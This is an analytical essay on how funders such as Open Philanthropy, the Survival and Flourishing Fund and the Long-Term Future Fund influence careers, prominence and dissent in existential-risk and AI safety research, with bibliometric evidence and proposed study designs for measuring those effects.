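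Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy worked on AI governance and policy, responded to wider complaints in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the funding opportunities it saw, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said its grantees often disagreed with it and with one another, and some campaigned for nearly opposite policies. By his account, it had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He added that it also advised more than twenty other donors, who had given tens of millions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks over the previous year, including some to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

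This is good evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy funded only people who shared its views. It is less informative about how often disagreement hurt an applicant, because "hundreds" could be a large or a small share of everyone funded. A funder may also happily support someone who disagrees with it about AI and still react badly to criticism of itself. Habryka made this distinction. His best guess was that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics, but that someone could well lose a grant for publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz.

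Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much donors other than Good Ventures mattered. Habryka expected Good Ventures to supply more than 90 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, which would have left little for anyone Good Ventures disliked. Muehlhauser thought Habryka's figures were too high, especially for his own team.

Muehlhauser did confirm that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He thought this should have little effect on people's plans, since other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and his team had spent years looking for promising groups. In his view, good proposals were missing. Habryka suspected that this was partly because Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's past funding choices had left Muehlhauser's team out of touch with the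 people who could do the work.

Both could be right. Suppose conservatives hear that the field's largest donor will not pay for their kind of advocacy, and most of them go into other work. A grantmaker who later looks for conservative groups will honestly report that there are few good ones. The donor's preference would then have reduced the number of applicants through structural selection, and perhaps also through a chilling effect, if some conservatives overestimated how far the preference went. Muehlhauser's complaint about wrong guesses suggests that people do overestimate it, although they would have less to guess about if funders explained rejections more fully.

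### A recommendation withdrawn

On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published the recommendations from its main round, including one for John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. It publicly withdrew that recommendation on 3 October. In an explanation quoted by Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the round's donors would not pay the rest of the recommended money.

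By the fund's own account, it withdrew the money over things Wentworth had said, which makes this overt exclusion. The fund was not necessarily wrong to do so, since most funders would probably withdraw a grant over some kinds of public statement.

Manifund does not repeat the statements, but their content affects how other grantees might respond. If a fund withdraws money because a researcher disputes its priorities, its other grantees have reason to keep their own doubts quiet. If the remarks had nothing to do with research, the grantees learn only that the fund cares about their public conduct. Grantees who don't know the reason may be careful both about disputing the fund's priorities and about how they behave in public.

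Disagreement with the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not always have such consequences. *SFF is very suboptimal*, in which an evaluator complained about the workload, was about this same round. The evaluator rated the fund's decisions as moderately good and thought they probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund, replied in public. According to Manifund, he had also acknowledged that the round caused "confusion and uncertainty" and that some applications recommended by evaluators did not go ahead. The fund could evidently take criticism of its procedures from someone it had asked to help, but an applicant who needed its money might still hesitate to write the same post.

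### When the university had the power

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, not a donor, ended the Future of Humanity Institute by declining to renew its contracts. *‘Eugenics on steroids’*, a Guardian feature about the institute's legacy, reports that it shut without warning, but its staff had presumably known for months that it would close.

Sandberg blamed "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The site's account of the institute's funding supports part of this complaint. Open Philanthropy granted the institute £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it was never spent because the faculty had limited capacity to process new appointments and later froze hiring.

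This account comes mostly from the institute's side, and the faculty may have had good reasons. A large group working on AI and biological weapons is an unusual fit for a philosophy faculty, and its contracts take work to administer. If that workload was the reason, the institute's researchers lost their posts through structural selection, whereas if the faculty wanted to be rid of the institute's ideas, it was overt exclusion of a whole group. Sandberg's phrase fits the workload explanation better but does not rule out the other.

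The closure also removed a place where people had criticised the field from within. Cremer was at the institute when she and Kemp attacked the ideas of its founder, Nick Bostrom, and the institute was involved in the workshop behind the pluralism statement less than a year before it closed. University posts can protect researchers from donor pressure, but these depended on a faculty that did not want to keep them. Researchers who left for independent non-profits were no longer under the faculty's control but became more dependent on donors.

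### Why silence and complaint are hard to interpret

Testimony is most reliable about what witnesses themselves felt and did. If a senior scholar says she advised against publishing a paper because she feared for her grants, fear affected her advice, whatever the funder would have done. Cremer and Kemp were reporting other people's fears, so their evidence is somewhat weaker. Moskovitz's acceptance that he might have caused a chilling effect deserves extra weight because it did not help his case.

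Witnesses are much less reliable about why a funder rejected them. In the grantmaking.ai round, about 94 per cent of applications failed. Suppose a critic applies to a fund with that failure rate and initially thinks it equally likely that the fund is fair or that it rejects every critic. A rejection should raise her estimate that it rejects critics from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent, because a fair fund would probably have rejected her too. Losing an existing grant is stronger evidence. If fair funders renew 80 per cent of grants like hers, a refusal to renew should raise her estimate from 50 to 83 per cent. She may still be wrong, and a friend who hears only that she criticised a funder and lost her grant will probably be too confident that the two are connected.

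Surveys reach more people than a public dispute, but their results depend on who answers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what made it hard to study how AI affects people. The main obstacles were lack of time, money and access to participants, and many respondents described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Bo and colleagues warn that the people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in such research. The study also recruited mainly through one conference, and people who had left the field for lack of money would have had little reason to attend it. The shortage of money that respondents reported for this kind of research is also different from a fear of offending a funder.

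The number of researchers who openly disagree with a funder doesn't show how many privately do. For example, two fields might each have 100 researchers, one main funder and nine open critics. If ten people disagree with the funder in the first field and sixty in the second, only one person is hiding their opinion in the first, but 51 are in the second. Asking the silent researchers whether they are afraid may not reveal this difference, because people who are afraid of a funder may also be afraid to admit it.

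The nine who do speak are unlikely to be typical. Some have secure jobs, and others have already lost their funding and have little left to lose. People who are angry about a rejection may complain more than people who quietly changed topic to avoid one. Many public complaints may even be a sign that complaining is fairly safe in that field. Praise is also hard to interpret, because a grantee who depends on a funder might praise it out of either gratitude or fear.

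## What do publication records show about who is prominent?

Publication records avoid some of these difficulties, because they exist whether or not researchers want to talk about their funders. They show who writes a lot, whose work other people cite, and who works with whom. If funding makes researchers prominent, the best-funded researchers should have the most publications and citations.

### How Jehn and colleagues mapped the literature

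In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Many were irrelevant, because people also use "existential risk" for threats to a single person or industry. The team sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it, so two papers don't look closely related just because both cite a famous book.

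Software grouped the linked documents into clusters. The team then read titles and abstracts and dropped any cluster that most members thought irrelevant. The remaining ten clusters contain 1,105 documents and cover the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security after catastrophes, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnologies. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI.

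Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Nuclear war researchers had their own literature decades before anyone used these two terms, and they mostly still don't use them. A leading expert on nuclear winter might therefore hardly appear in the data.

The method also separated some critics from the rest of the field. About half of the original documents shared too few references with the main group, or had incomplete reference lists in OpenAlex, so the team checked these by hand. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* was one of them. The team was unlikely to overlook that paper, because Kemp also co-wrote the review. But critics who draw on other disciplines will tend to be missing from any map based on shared references, which will make the field look more united than it is.

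Open Philanthropy paid for the review, which nevertheless suggested more research on risks other than AI.

### Where the authors work and how many are women

Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. Most of the rest came from other rich countries, including substantial numbers from Germany, Australia and Canada. Authors are counted by where they worked when they published, so a Portuguese researcher working in Berkeley would count as an author in the United States. The search used English phrases, so it probably missed work in other languages. Jehn and colleagues think this concentration makes it hard for people elsewhere to enter the field, but they did not track anyone who tried.

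About 75 per cent of the authors were men, according to a program that guesses gender from first names. The program can't identify people who are neither men nor women, and it has little information when an author publishes under initials or has a name that both sexes use. Its guesses are more reliable for a whole field than for any one person. If the program is equally likely to misclassify men and women, its errors make a male-dominated field look more balanced than it is. For example, if it misclassifies 5 per cent of each sex, a field that is 22 per cent women will appear to be about 25 per cent women.

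None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. Ten people picked at random from a field that is a quarter women would all be men about 6 per cent of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup>). But many of the ten work on food security, where about 85 per cent of authors are men. If all ten came from that cluster, the chance would be about 20 per cent. The list is therefore weak evidence that women who enter the field find it harder to become prolific. The evidence that fewer women than men publish in the field is much stronger.

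Jehn and colleagues suggest several causes of the gender gap, including the shortage of women in the technical subjects many researchers come from, biased professional networks, and a lack of female role models. They did not test these explanations. The pandemic and biotechnology clusters came closest to an even balance of women and men, so the subjects the field recruits from probably explain some of the gap.

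### The most prolific authors worked at small institutes

The two most prolific authors were Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). In 2015 they co-wrote one of the two papers that most of the food security cluster builds on.

According to GCRI, it ran on $100,000 to $150,000 a year for several years up to 2018. This paid for Baum's full-time work and some part-time help, mostly from two colleagues who spent most of their time on unrelated jobs. Baum often accepted pay well below the market rate. The institute spent all its funds every year, and an outside analyst called its budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

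ALLFED was larger but still small. It spent $860,831 in 2023 and $1,016,087 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Allfed Institute*, a summary of its tax filings. It did not pay Denkenberger in either year.

An early overview by Open Philanthropy put the annual budget of Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford at about $1.1 million, almost nine times GCRI's $125,000. FHI later received far larger grants. Baum and Denkenberger still published more documents in this literature than anyone at FHI, so the simplest version of the claim, that the best-funded people publish the most, is wrong.

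However, Jehn and colleagues found their documents by searching for certain terms, which favours people like Baum. GCRI exists to study global catastrophic risk, so its papers tend to use that phrase. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models may have much more money but never use the phrase. Suppose AI safety researchers write two papers a year and 2 per cent contain a search term, while researchers at small institutes write five a year and 80 per cent contain one. The second group would appear 100 times as prolific per person (4 counted papers a year against 0.04), despite writing only two and a half times as much.

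The ranking also gives every co-author full credit for a paper. Someone with nine papers, each written with two other people, ranks above someone who wrote five alone. If co-authors split the credit equally, the first person would have three papers and the second five. The food security and foundations clusters each have a small group of authors who produce most of the documents. In food security, at least, this probably reflects the small number of people working on the subject more than generous funding.

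An institute with a small budget can also depend on its donors. Denkenberger (2025) reports in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would get far less because the fund was shifting towards AI safety. Open Philanthropy had never given it a grant and offered no direct reason. ALLFED asked the public for $800,000 and warned that it would otherwise have to cut its budget by half. Its tax filing lists net assets of $1.76 million at the end of 2024, enough for about 21 months at that year's rate of spending. It was therefore not about to close, though some of that money may have been set aside for particular projects.

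Jehn's team had searched OpenAlex before that cut. A publication count mostly reflects money from years earlier, so Denkenberger could remain near the top of the list for some time after ALLFED had shrunk. When the review came out, Jehn wrote online that it felt "a bit like a requiem to the field", because every researcher Jehn had recently spoken to working on risks other than AI was worried about the field's future.

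### Donors and the choice of subject

Money may have had more effect on what GCRI studied than on how much it published. Baum wanted to work across many risks, but found that donors almost always paid for work on particular ones. Emphasising AI and nuclear weapons had brought GCRI more money by 2018. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists nine new publications, all on AI, and attributes this focus to funding from one donor, Gordon Irlam.

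Nothing in the report suggests that Irlam told GCRI what to conclude, but his interest as a donor helped decide which topics it studied. The nine publications include a survey of projects trying to build human-level AI and a paper arguing that AI ethics neglects animals and other nonhumans. Counting Baum's publications would show a productive year but not that influence.

GCRI also spent time on newcomers, despite its small size. In 2021, 96 people answered its open invitation to ask for advice, and its staff spoke to 81 of them. The participants came from 24 countries. Twelve people who had worked with the institute became its first fellows that year, eight of them through the 2021 programme. These figures don't measure how many people went on to careers in the field, but they suggest that a researcher without a large budget can influence who enters it.

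### Citations and secure jobs

Ranking researchers by influence produces a different group. Jehn and colleagues looked at citations and OpenAlex's relevance score, and found that three works stood out: Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks; *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković and others; and *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord. They named Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković as the field's most influential researchers, of whom only Ćirković was also among the most prolific. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of the three works.

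Bostrom and Ord both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had much more money than GCRI. This gives some support to the claim that money buys prominence. However, Bostrom published the 2002 paper three years before setting up the institute, so the institute's donors could not have paid for it. The paper's success may instead have helped to attract them. The institute's money could have helped the later books, since a funded post gives an author time to write and a well-known institute helps a book find readers.

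People who define terms early also collect citations. Jehn and colleagues think that many papers in other clusters cite the foundational works for their definitions. An author can cite Bostrom's definition without being persuaded by his arguments, or even while attacking them.

Publication and citation counts don't measure job security. Baum was the most prolific author, or close to it, while running an institute that emptied its bank account every year. Bostrom was the most cited, but his Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Someone with three papers and a permanent post at an AI company may be much more secure than either, yet would barely appear in this literature. For researchers at Marta's stage, that security may matter more than ranking high on a list of authors.

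### Reports and forum posts

Much of the field's work never reaches a journal. Technical research on AI safety often appears on the Alignment Forum, and research on other catastrophic risks often appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect AI alignment research, which found that only a small fraction had been published through conventional academic channels. OpenAlex also misses most blogs and newspaper articles, because they lack the permanent identifiers that journals give their papers.

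Someone who built a reputation on a forum could therefore win grants, advise a funder and supervise fellows without appearing in the rankings. If grantmakers read the forums more than the journals, the rankings leave out the prominence that matters most for getting a grant.

On a personal website, Baum (2026) lists seven articles on democracy and catastrophic risk published in GCRI's own series between April 2025 and July 2026, but only two journal papers from 2025 and 2026. Someone who later counts only journal papers might conclude that Baum had slowed down, when the main change was where the work appeared.

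### Who writes with whom

Prominence also depends on contacts, some of which show up in co-authorship records. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often AI safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as biased software. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed.

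They then mapped the collaborations among 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and report that 83.1 per cent were within one field. If the purely safety and purely ethics authors had paired at random, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

The divide may be narrower than this suggests. About half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, and the published percentages for the two fields are exactly consistent with each other if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded. The 83.1 per cent therefore seems to describe only authors whose records were entirely in one field. However, a single keyword from the other field's list could make an author count as mixed, so some mixed authors may not really work in both fields.

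Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of them. Most of this concentration arises because a few AI researchers have a great many co-authors, since the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. It is therefore weak evidence that a few people control the connection between the fields. There is better evidence that the fields are separate, since only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

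Because grantmakers rely on referrals, this gap could hold back newcomers from AI ethics, who may be unknown to them despite having many publications. Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap partly to separate conferences, departments and sources of funding. But they collected no data on funding, and two groups that study different problems would often write separately even if one donor paid for both.

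### Funding and papers out of step

In 2026 an independent compiler published a dataset of 323 events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including new organisations, papers and grants. The compiler also counted preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and compared the number on each topic with the grants it had received. The number of preprints on a topic rarely matched its funding. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, had the largest mismatch, with about 37 times as many preprints as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in listed grants. AI governance had more funding than would be expected from its number of preprints.

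The 37-fold gap is probably much too large. AI companies pay many interpretability researchers directly, through salaries rather than grants. Another $83.6 million in the dataset had no specific safety topic. If 5 per cent of that paid for interpretability, the gap would be about 7-fold. People who work on policy often write briefings for officials instead of academic papers, which may explain the governance result.

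The dataset is more useful for showing how the field's focus has changed. Philosophy and broad strategy made up 67 per cent of the recorded events from 2005 to 2013, but 6 per cent from 2024 to mid-2026, when technical work made up about 60 per cent. Anthropic had the most recorded events of any organisation in the later period. The compiler warns that the counts partly reflect a more thorough search of recent years, but the shift is probably too large for that to be the only cause. The people who became prominent by defining existential risk may therefore have less influence over newcomers to AI safety than their citations suggest.

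None of these sources links individual grants to individual careers. Jehn and colleagues counted publications without recording who paid for each one, Roytburg and Miller recorded collaborations, and the compiler of the 2026 dataset tracked money by topic, not by recipient. The sources show how concentrated the field is, but not why. Even Baum's long publication record does not show how much more GCRI would have produced with the $1.5 million it was trying to raise in 2018, or who else might have become as prolific with GCRI's modest budget.

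## How could the effect of funders on careers be measured?

Measuring a funder's effect on someone's career requires comparing that career with the one they would have had without the funding. Suppose Marta wins a BlueDot grant and five years later works at a government safety institute. She might have got there without the grant, perhaps a year later and after working at a software company. Nobody can observe the career she would have had without the grant, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who didn't receive one.

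They also have to decide what to compare Marta's career with. They could ask how she would have done with a different funder or none, or how she would have done with the same funder and the same abilities but a different view, such as that nuclear war is a greater danger than AI. The answers may be only weakly related. Grants could make a large difference to careers even if funders ignored applicants' views, and a funder could penalise a view without ending many careers if the people it turned away easily found money elsewhere.

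### People a survey would miss

The cheapest study would ask people in the field whether a funder had ever held their views against them. Suppose 200 people enter the field and 30 of them lose a grant after criticising a funder. If 24 of those 30 leave and everyone else stays, a survey of the remaining 176 will include only six people who lost a grant this way, or about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those who entered. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by those who came through it. The survey would also miss anyone who read about the field, decided that its funders would not want them, and chose another career.

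A better study would start from a list made early on, such as everyone who took a BlueDot course in 2024, and trace everyone on it, including those who never applied for funding. It would still miss people in other careers, such as accounting, who never took the course.

With the right records, researchers can trace people thoroughly. For *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied staff in American laboratories whose grant money arrived late. When someone disappeared from US tax and earnings records, the researchers looked for that person in the 2020 census. About half of those whom the delays pushed out of American jobs seemed to have left the country. According to publication records, about 87 per cent of those pushed out published less than before.

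Existential risk researchers move between countries, and no single tax office has records on all of them. Someone tracing them would have to rely on staff pages, professional profiles, papers and forum posts. A person missing from all of these may have left the field or taken a government job that does not allow a public profile.

### Applicants just above and below a funding line

A funder that scores its applicants could help researchers compare those who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as the Dutch grant study did. The funder would give the researchers every applicant's score and funding decision, and the researchers would find out where each applicant worked a few years later.

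The comparison between narrow winners and narrow losers fails if grantmakers push favoured applicants over the line, which is easy to do in a field where many grantmakers and applicants know one another. *Early-career setback and future career impact* describes checks for this kind of problem. Its 561 narrow winners and 623 narrow losers did not differ significantly on ten characteristics, including sex, experience and earlier publications, and scores did not cluster suspiciously just above the line.

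Many funders in existential risk have no clear line between the applicants they fund and those they reject. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, the evaluators' discussions and the donors' final adjustments make the line less clear. Researchers can still use such a line if crossing it makes a grant much more likely. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants just above the line get a grant, compared with 20 per cent just below it, and 55 per cent of those above stay in the field, compared with 45 per cent of those below. If crossing the line affects careers only through the money, the 50-point difference in funding produced the 10-point difference in staying, so a grant raises the chance of staying by about 20 percentage points (10/50).

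The Long-Term Future Fund may have accidentally created a useful comparison. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the fund was unsure how much money it would have, so it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants above its bar. Researchers could compare the best-rated people on hold with the lowest-rated people who were paid, since the fund considered both groups worth supporting. But if the fund paid the people on hold a few months later, the comparison would measure the effect of waiting rather than of rejection.

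A large gap in later careers between applicants just above and just below the funding line would mean that a grant changed the careers of people the funder was unsure about. It would show little about the effect on applicants everyone admired, and nothing about whether the scores were fair. If reviewers took two points off every critic's score, critics on both sides of the line would have received the same penalty, so comparing them would not reveal it.

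### When a funder leaves

When a funder leaves, its grantees lose money whether or not they deserved to, so researchers could compare their later careers with those of similar people who had other funders. This would require a list of the grantees, the share of each person's income that the funder provided, and their jobs before and after it left.

Suppose that, before FTX collapsed, 85 per cent of the AI researchers who relied on its Future Fund would normally have stayed in the field for another two years, compared with 90 per cent of those with other funders. If the figures for the two years after the collapse were 60 and 80 per cent, the gap would have grown from 5 percentage points to 20, and the estimated effect of the collapse would be the extra 15. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the collapse.

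Tham and colleagues studied the effect of late renewals of the NIH's main research grant, the R01. They included only grants the NIH had agreed to renew, so every laboratory had been judged worth funding. More than a fifth of the renewals arrived over 30 days late. In laboratories with only one R01, a delay made staff three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of about 40 per cent. The rise was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, with no detectable effect on faculty. Staff in laboratories with several R01s were unaffected.

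That last result is a useful check, because a general trend driving people out of science should have affected the laboratories with several grants too. A study of FTX could make the same check with organisations for which the Future Fund was one of many donors.

The effect of the FTX collapse on careers is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and interest in AI safety grew quickly. A researcher who lost her FTX grant and found a job in AI safety the next spring might have found it because of ChatGPT. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs its own grant rounds, and its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grantee who was writing software for clinical trials. After GPT-4 came out, the grantee's team switched to AI safety, and the grantee later worked on a project at Anthropic. Someone who looked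 only at the grant and the later job might have wrongly concluded that one led to the other.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people within one subject, since ChatGPT should have helped AI safety researchers with and without FTX money about equally. The effects on other funders are harder to deal with. People who lost FTX grants applied elsewhere, so the comparison group faced more competition. If some people in that group lost their funding as a result, the study would underestimate the harm.

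Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 is closer to a test of what happens when a donor dislikes a topic or a community. One could compare researchers on digital minds, one of the areas it left, with researchers on neighbouring topics it kept. But Good Ventures chose which areas to leave, and may have chosen ones that other donors would also avoid. Grantees in those areas might then have struggled even if it had stayed. The comparison would also include only a small number of researchers.

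The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 is the least promising of the three. The fund was already making few grants by 2025, so a comparison of careers just before and after the closure would cover two periods with few grants. The fund also passed its remaining money to its successor and Lightcone Commons, and BlueDot started making grants at scale the same year. A study should instead look at the fall in grants in 2025 and follow people who would have applied then.

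All three departures could show how much people depended on a funder they already had. They couldn't show how that funder had chosen them.

### The same proposal with a different applicant

An experiment could directly test whether grantmakers respond to an applicant's views. Researchers would write several realistic proposals and make versions of each that differ only in what they reveal about the applicant. For example, one version of a proposal on vaccine stockpiles could mention the applicant's published essay criticising longtermism, while another could mention an essay on an uncontroversial topic. Versions could also differ in whether they include a recommendation from a MATS mentor. Each grantmaker would score one randomly chosen version of each proposal.

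The experiment's four combinations of essay and recommendation could also show whether grantmakers forgive criticism from people who come recommended. If critics lost a point only when they had no recommendation, the penalty would fall mostly on outsiders.

If forty grantmakers each scored ten proposals, the study would have 400 scores, half of them for critics' proposals. If scores on a ten-point scale typically vary by about two points, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a penalty of about 0.6 points. That is fairly precise for such a small group, though forty people would be much of the field's grantmaking staff.

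The choice of view matters because some views may bear on the quality of the proposed work. A grantmaker who marks down an AI safety proposal because its author thinks AI is harmless may be judging the work. That explanation is much less plausible if the grantmaker marks down a plan for vaccine stockpiles because its author wrote an essay on longtermism.

The biggest difficulty is that grantmakers may guess what the experiment tests and score more fairly than usual. Sending fake applications to real funds would avoid this, but it would waste grantmakers' limited time, and the field is so small that they would soon notice nobody knew the applicants. A compromise is to ask grantmakers in advance to accept a few test proposals over the next year, without telling them which proposals are tests or what is being tested.

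A penalty for critics would be good evidence that grantmakers were willing to exclude people overtly. It would not show how many careers had suffered, because a critic who loses 0.6 points may still score high enough for a grant or get money from another funder. Even if there were no penalty, funders could still have affected the careers of people who never applied.

### Letting people admit to self-censorship

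List experiments let people answer a sensitive survey question without identifying themselves. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a grant proposal". People report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "I have left criticism of a funder out of something I published." If the average answer is 1.9 in the group with four statements and 2.2 in the group with five, about 30 per cent of people have left out such criticism.

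The researchers never learn which respondents the sensitive statement applies to. But anyone who answers "five" has admitted to every statement on the list, including the sensitive one, so at least one of the harmless statements should be untrue of almost everybody.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one in their answers, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. If all 400 had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would have been about 4.5 points. To reduce the list experiment's margin to 10 points, researchers would need 800 people per group, which would be hard to recruit from a small field.

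The researchers can also directly ask the group that saw four statements whether they have left out criticism. If 10 per cent say yes and the list suggests 30 per cent, then about 20 per cent are probably hiding it. That gap would be evidence of fear, but it wouldn't show whether the fear was justified. The researchers would also have to include people who have left the field to avoid the survivorship problem.

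### Mapping grants and contacts over time

Much of the data for a map of the field is already public. Manifund's Trace database covers more than 4,900 grants, worth $3.5 billion, from over 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 people Manifund has given budgets to, and their reasons for each grant. Researchers could add co-authorships, shared employers and fellowship mentors to this data, and see whether people usually met a grantmaker before or after they were first funded.

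Suppose a grantmaker already knew 5 per cent of the people who might have applied, but 40 per cent of those she funded. This might be favouritism, or she might know more of the good researchers because good researchers get to know one another. Knowing that the contact came before the grant helps only a little in distinguishing these explanations, since ability can lead first to contacts and then to grants.

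Changes in who makes the decisions would give a better comparison. When an evaluator leaves a panel, her former co-authors lose a contact there but are as able as before. If their success rate falls in the next round, but the rate for people who know the remaining evaluators does not, the contact probably mattered. A panel of a dozen gives few such cases, so a study would have to combine many rounds.

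Researchers could also compare how well grantees do after they are funded. If a grantmaker holds strangers to a higher standard, the strangers she funds should do better on average than the friends she funds. But she may also help her friends after the grant, which could hide the difference.

The public records have large gaps. About 123 grants are missing from the Long-Term Future Fund's public database, according to Manifund. Trace has itemised only 9 per cent of the money it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some gaps exist because grantees asked for privacy. Two recipients did not want public reports about their grants, according to *December 2021*, a Long-Term Future Fund grant report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021). The map would also leave out reference calls, which may matter most but are private almost everywhere.

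A complete map could show where structural selection was likely, for example if nearly everyone who got a first grant had worked within two links of a grantmaker. Showing that the links caused the grants would also require one of the other designs.

### Separating selection from persuasion

Even a perfect map would leave open why a field's opinions had changed. Suppose support for a view rises while its supporters receive most of the money. The grants may have helped supporters to multiply, or everyone may have read the same evidence and been persuaded. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two kinds of change. He devised it for evolution, but it works for any group whose members leave successors:

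change in support = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for someone who holds the view and 0 for someone who does not. *w* is the number of successors a person has, including herself if she stays, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the difference between her view and the average view of her successors. The first term measures selection, because the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive when people who hold the view have more successors. The second term, where E is the average over everyone, measures persuasion, because it is zero if all successors think as their predecessors did.

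For example, a field might have 100 people, half of whom hold the view. If each holder has two successors and everyone else has one, the next generation has 150 people, of whom 100 hold the view. Support has risen from 50 to 67 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. In the equation, dividing the covariance (0.25) by the average number of successors (1.5) gives the same rise of 16.7 percentage points.

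Now let some people change their minds:

| What happens | Holders among the 150 | Support | Due to selection | Due to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 100 | 67% | +16.7 points | 0 |
| One in ten of the non-holders' successors adopts the view | 105 | 70% | +16.7 points | +3.3 points |
| One in five of the holders' successors drops the view | 80 | 53% | +16.7 points | −13.3 points |

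In the last row, selection raised support for the view by 16.7 points and persuasion lowered it by 13.3. Because support hardly changed overall, an observer might wrongly conclude that funding had no effect on opinion.

Applying the equation to existential risk research would require knowing who trained whom and what each person believed on at least two dates. Published papers are an imperfect guide to beliefs if people soften what they write. Many newcomers also arrive without a mentor, so the equation needs a separate term for them. If 50 such newcomers joined the 150 people in the first row and 40 of the newcomers held the view, support would be 70 per cent, and the extra three points would come from recruitment outside the existing groups.

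The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show why people who held the view had more successors. A funder may have paid for their students, the holders may have been better teachers, or the view may have been correct and attracted good people. To find out, researchers could apply the equation before and after a funder leaves. If the holders' advantage disappeared soon after their main donor left, money was probably the cause of that advantage.

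### Asking the people who left

Interviews can explain career decisions that grant data don't record. Tham and colleagues interviewed six heads of laboratories that had experienced funding gaps. One remembered a technician who looked for other work because the money was uncertain and had started a new job by the time it came. A table of grants would show that laboratory as funded but wouldn't show that the technician had left.

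An interviewer studying existential risk research should draw names at random from lists of rejected applicants and former fellows. Volunteers would be easier to find but may be those with the strongest grievances. The interviewer would ask why each person left, what they expected from funders, and whether they avoided any topics. Asking people who stayed the same questions would provide a comparison.

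Applicants often don't know why they were rejected, so researchers need to check their accounts against the funder's records. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 recommendations had just spoken to an applicant who did not know that the fund had put grants on hold. That applicant could have told an interviewer about the wait, and the interviewer could then have found the reason for it in the fund's records.

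BlueDot already asks applicants for career grants what the money would change, for example whether they could start sooner or work full-time. Their answers would also help, though applicants have a reason to exaggerate. To check, researchers could follow up with those BlueDot rejected and see how many moved into the field anyway.

Scores, emails and minutes are also the best evidence of overt exclusion. If a grantmaker wrote "strong proposal, but she attacked our donor", researchers would not need statistics. A random sample of files could show how common such cases were. Suppose researchers read 60 randomly chosen rejections and find none that mention the applicant's views. If one rejection in twenty did mention them, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only about 5 per cent (0.95<sup>60</sup>), so the true share is probably lower than one in twenty.

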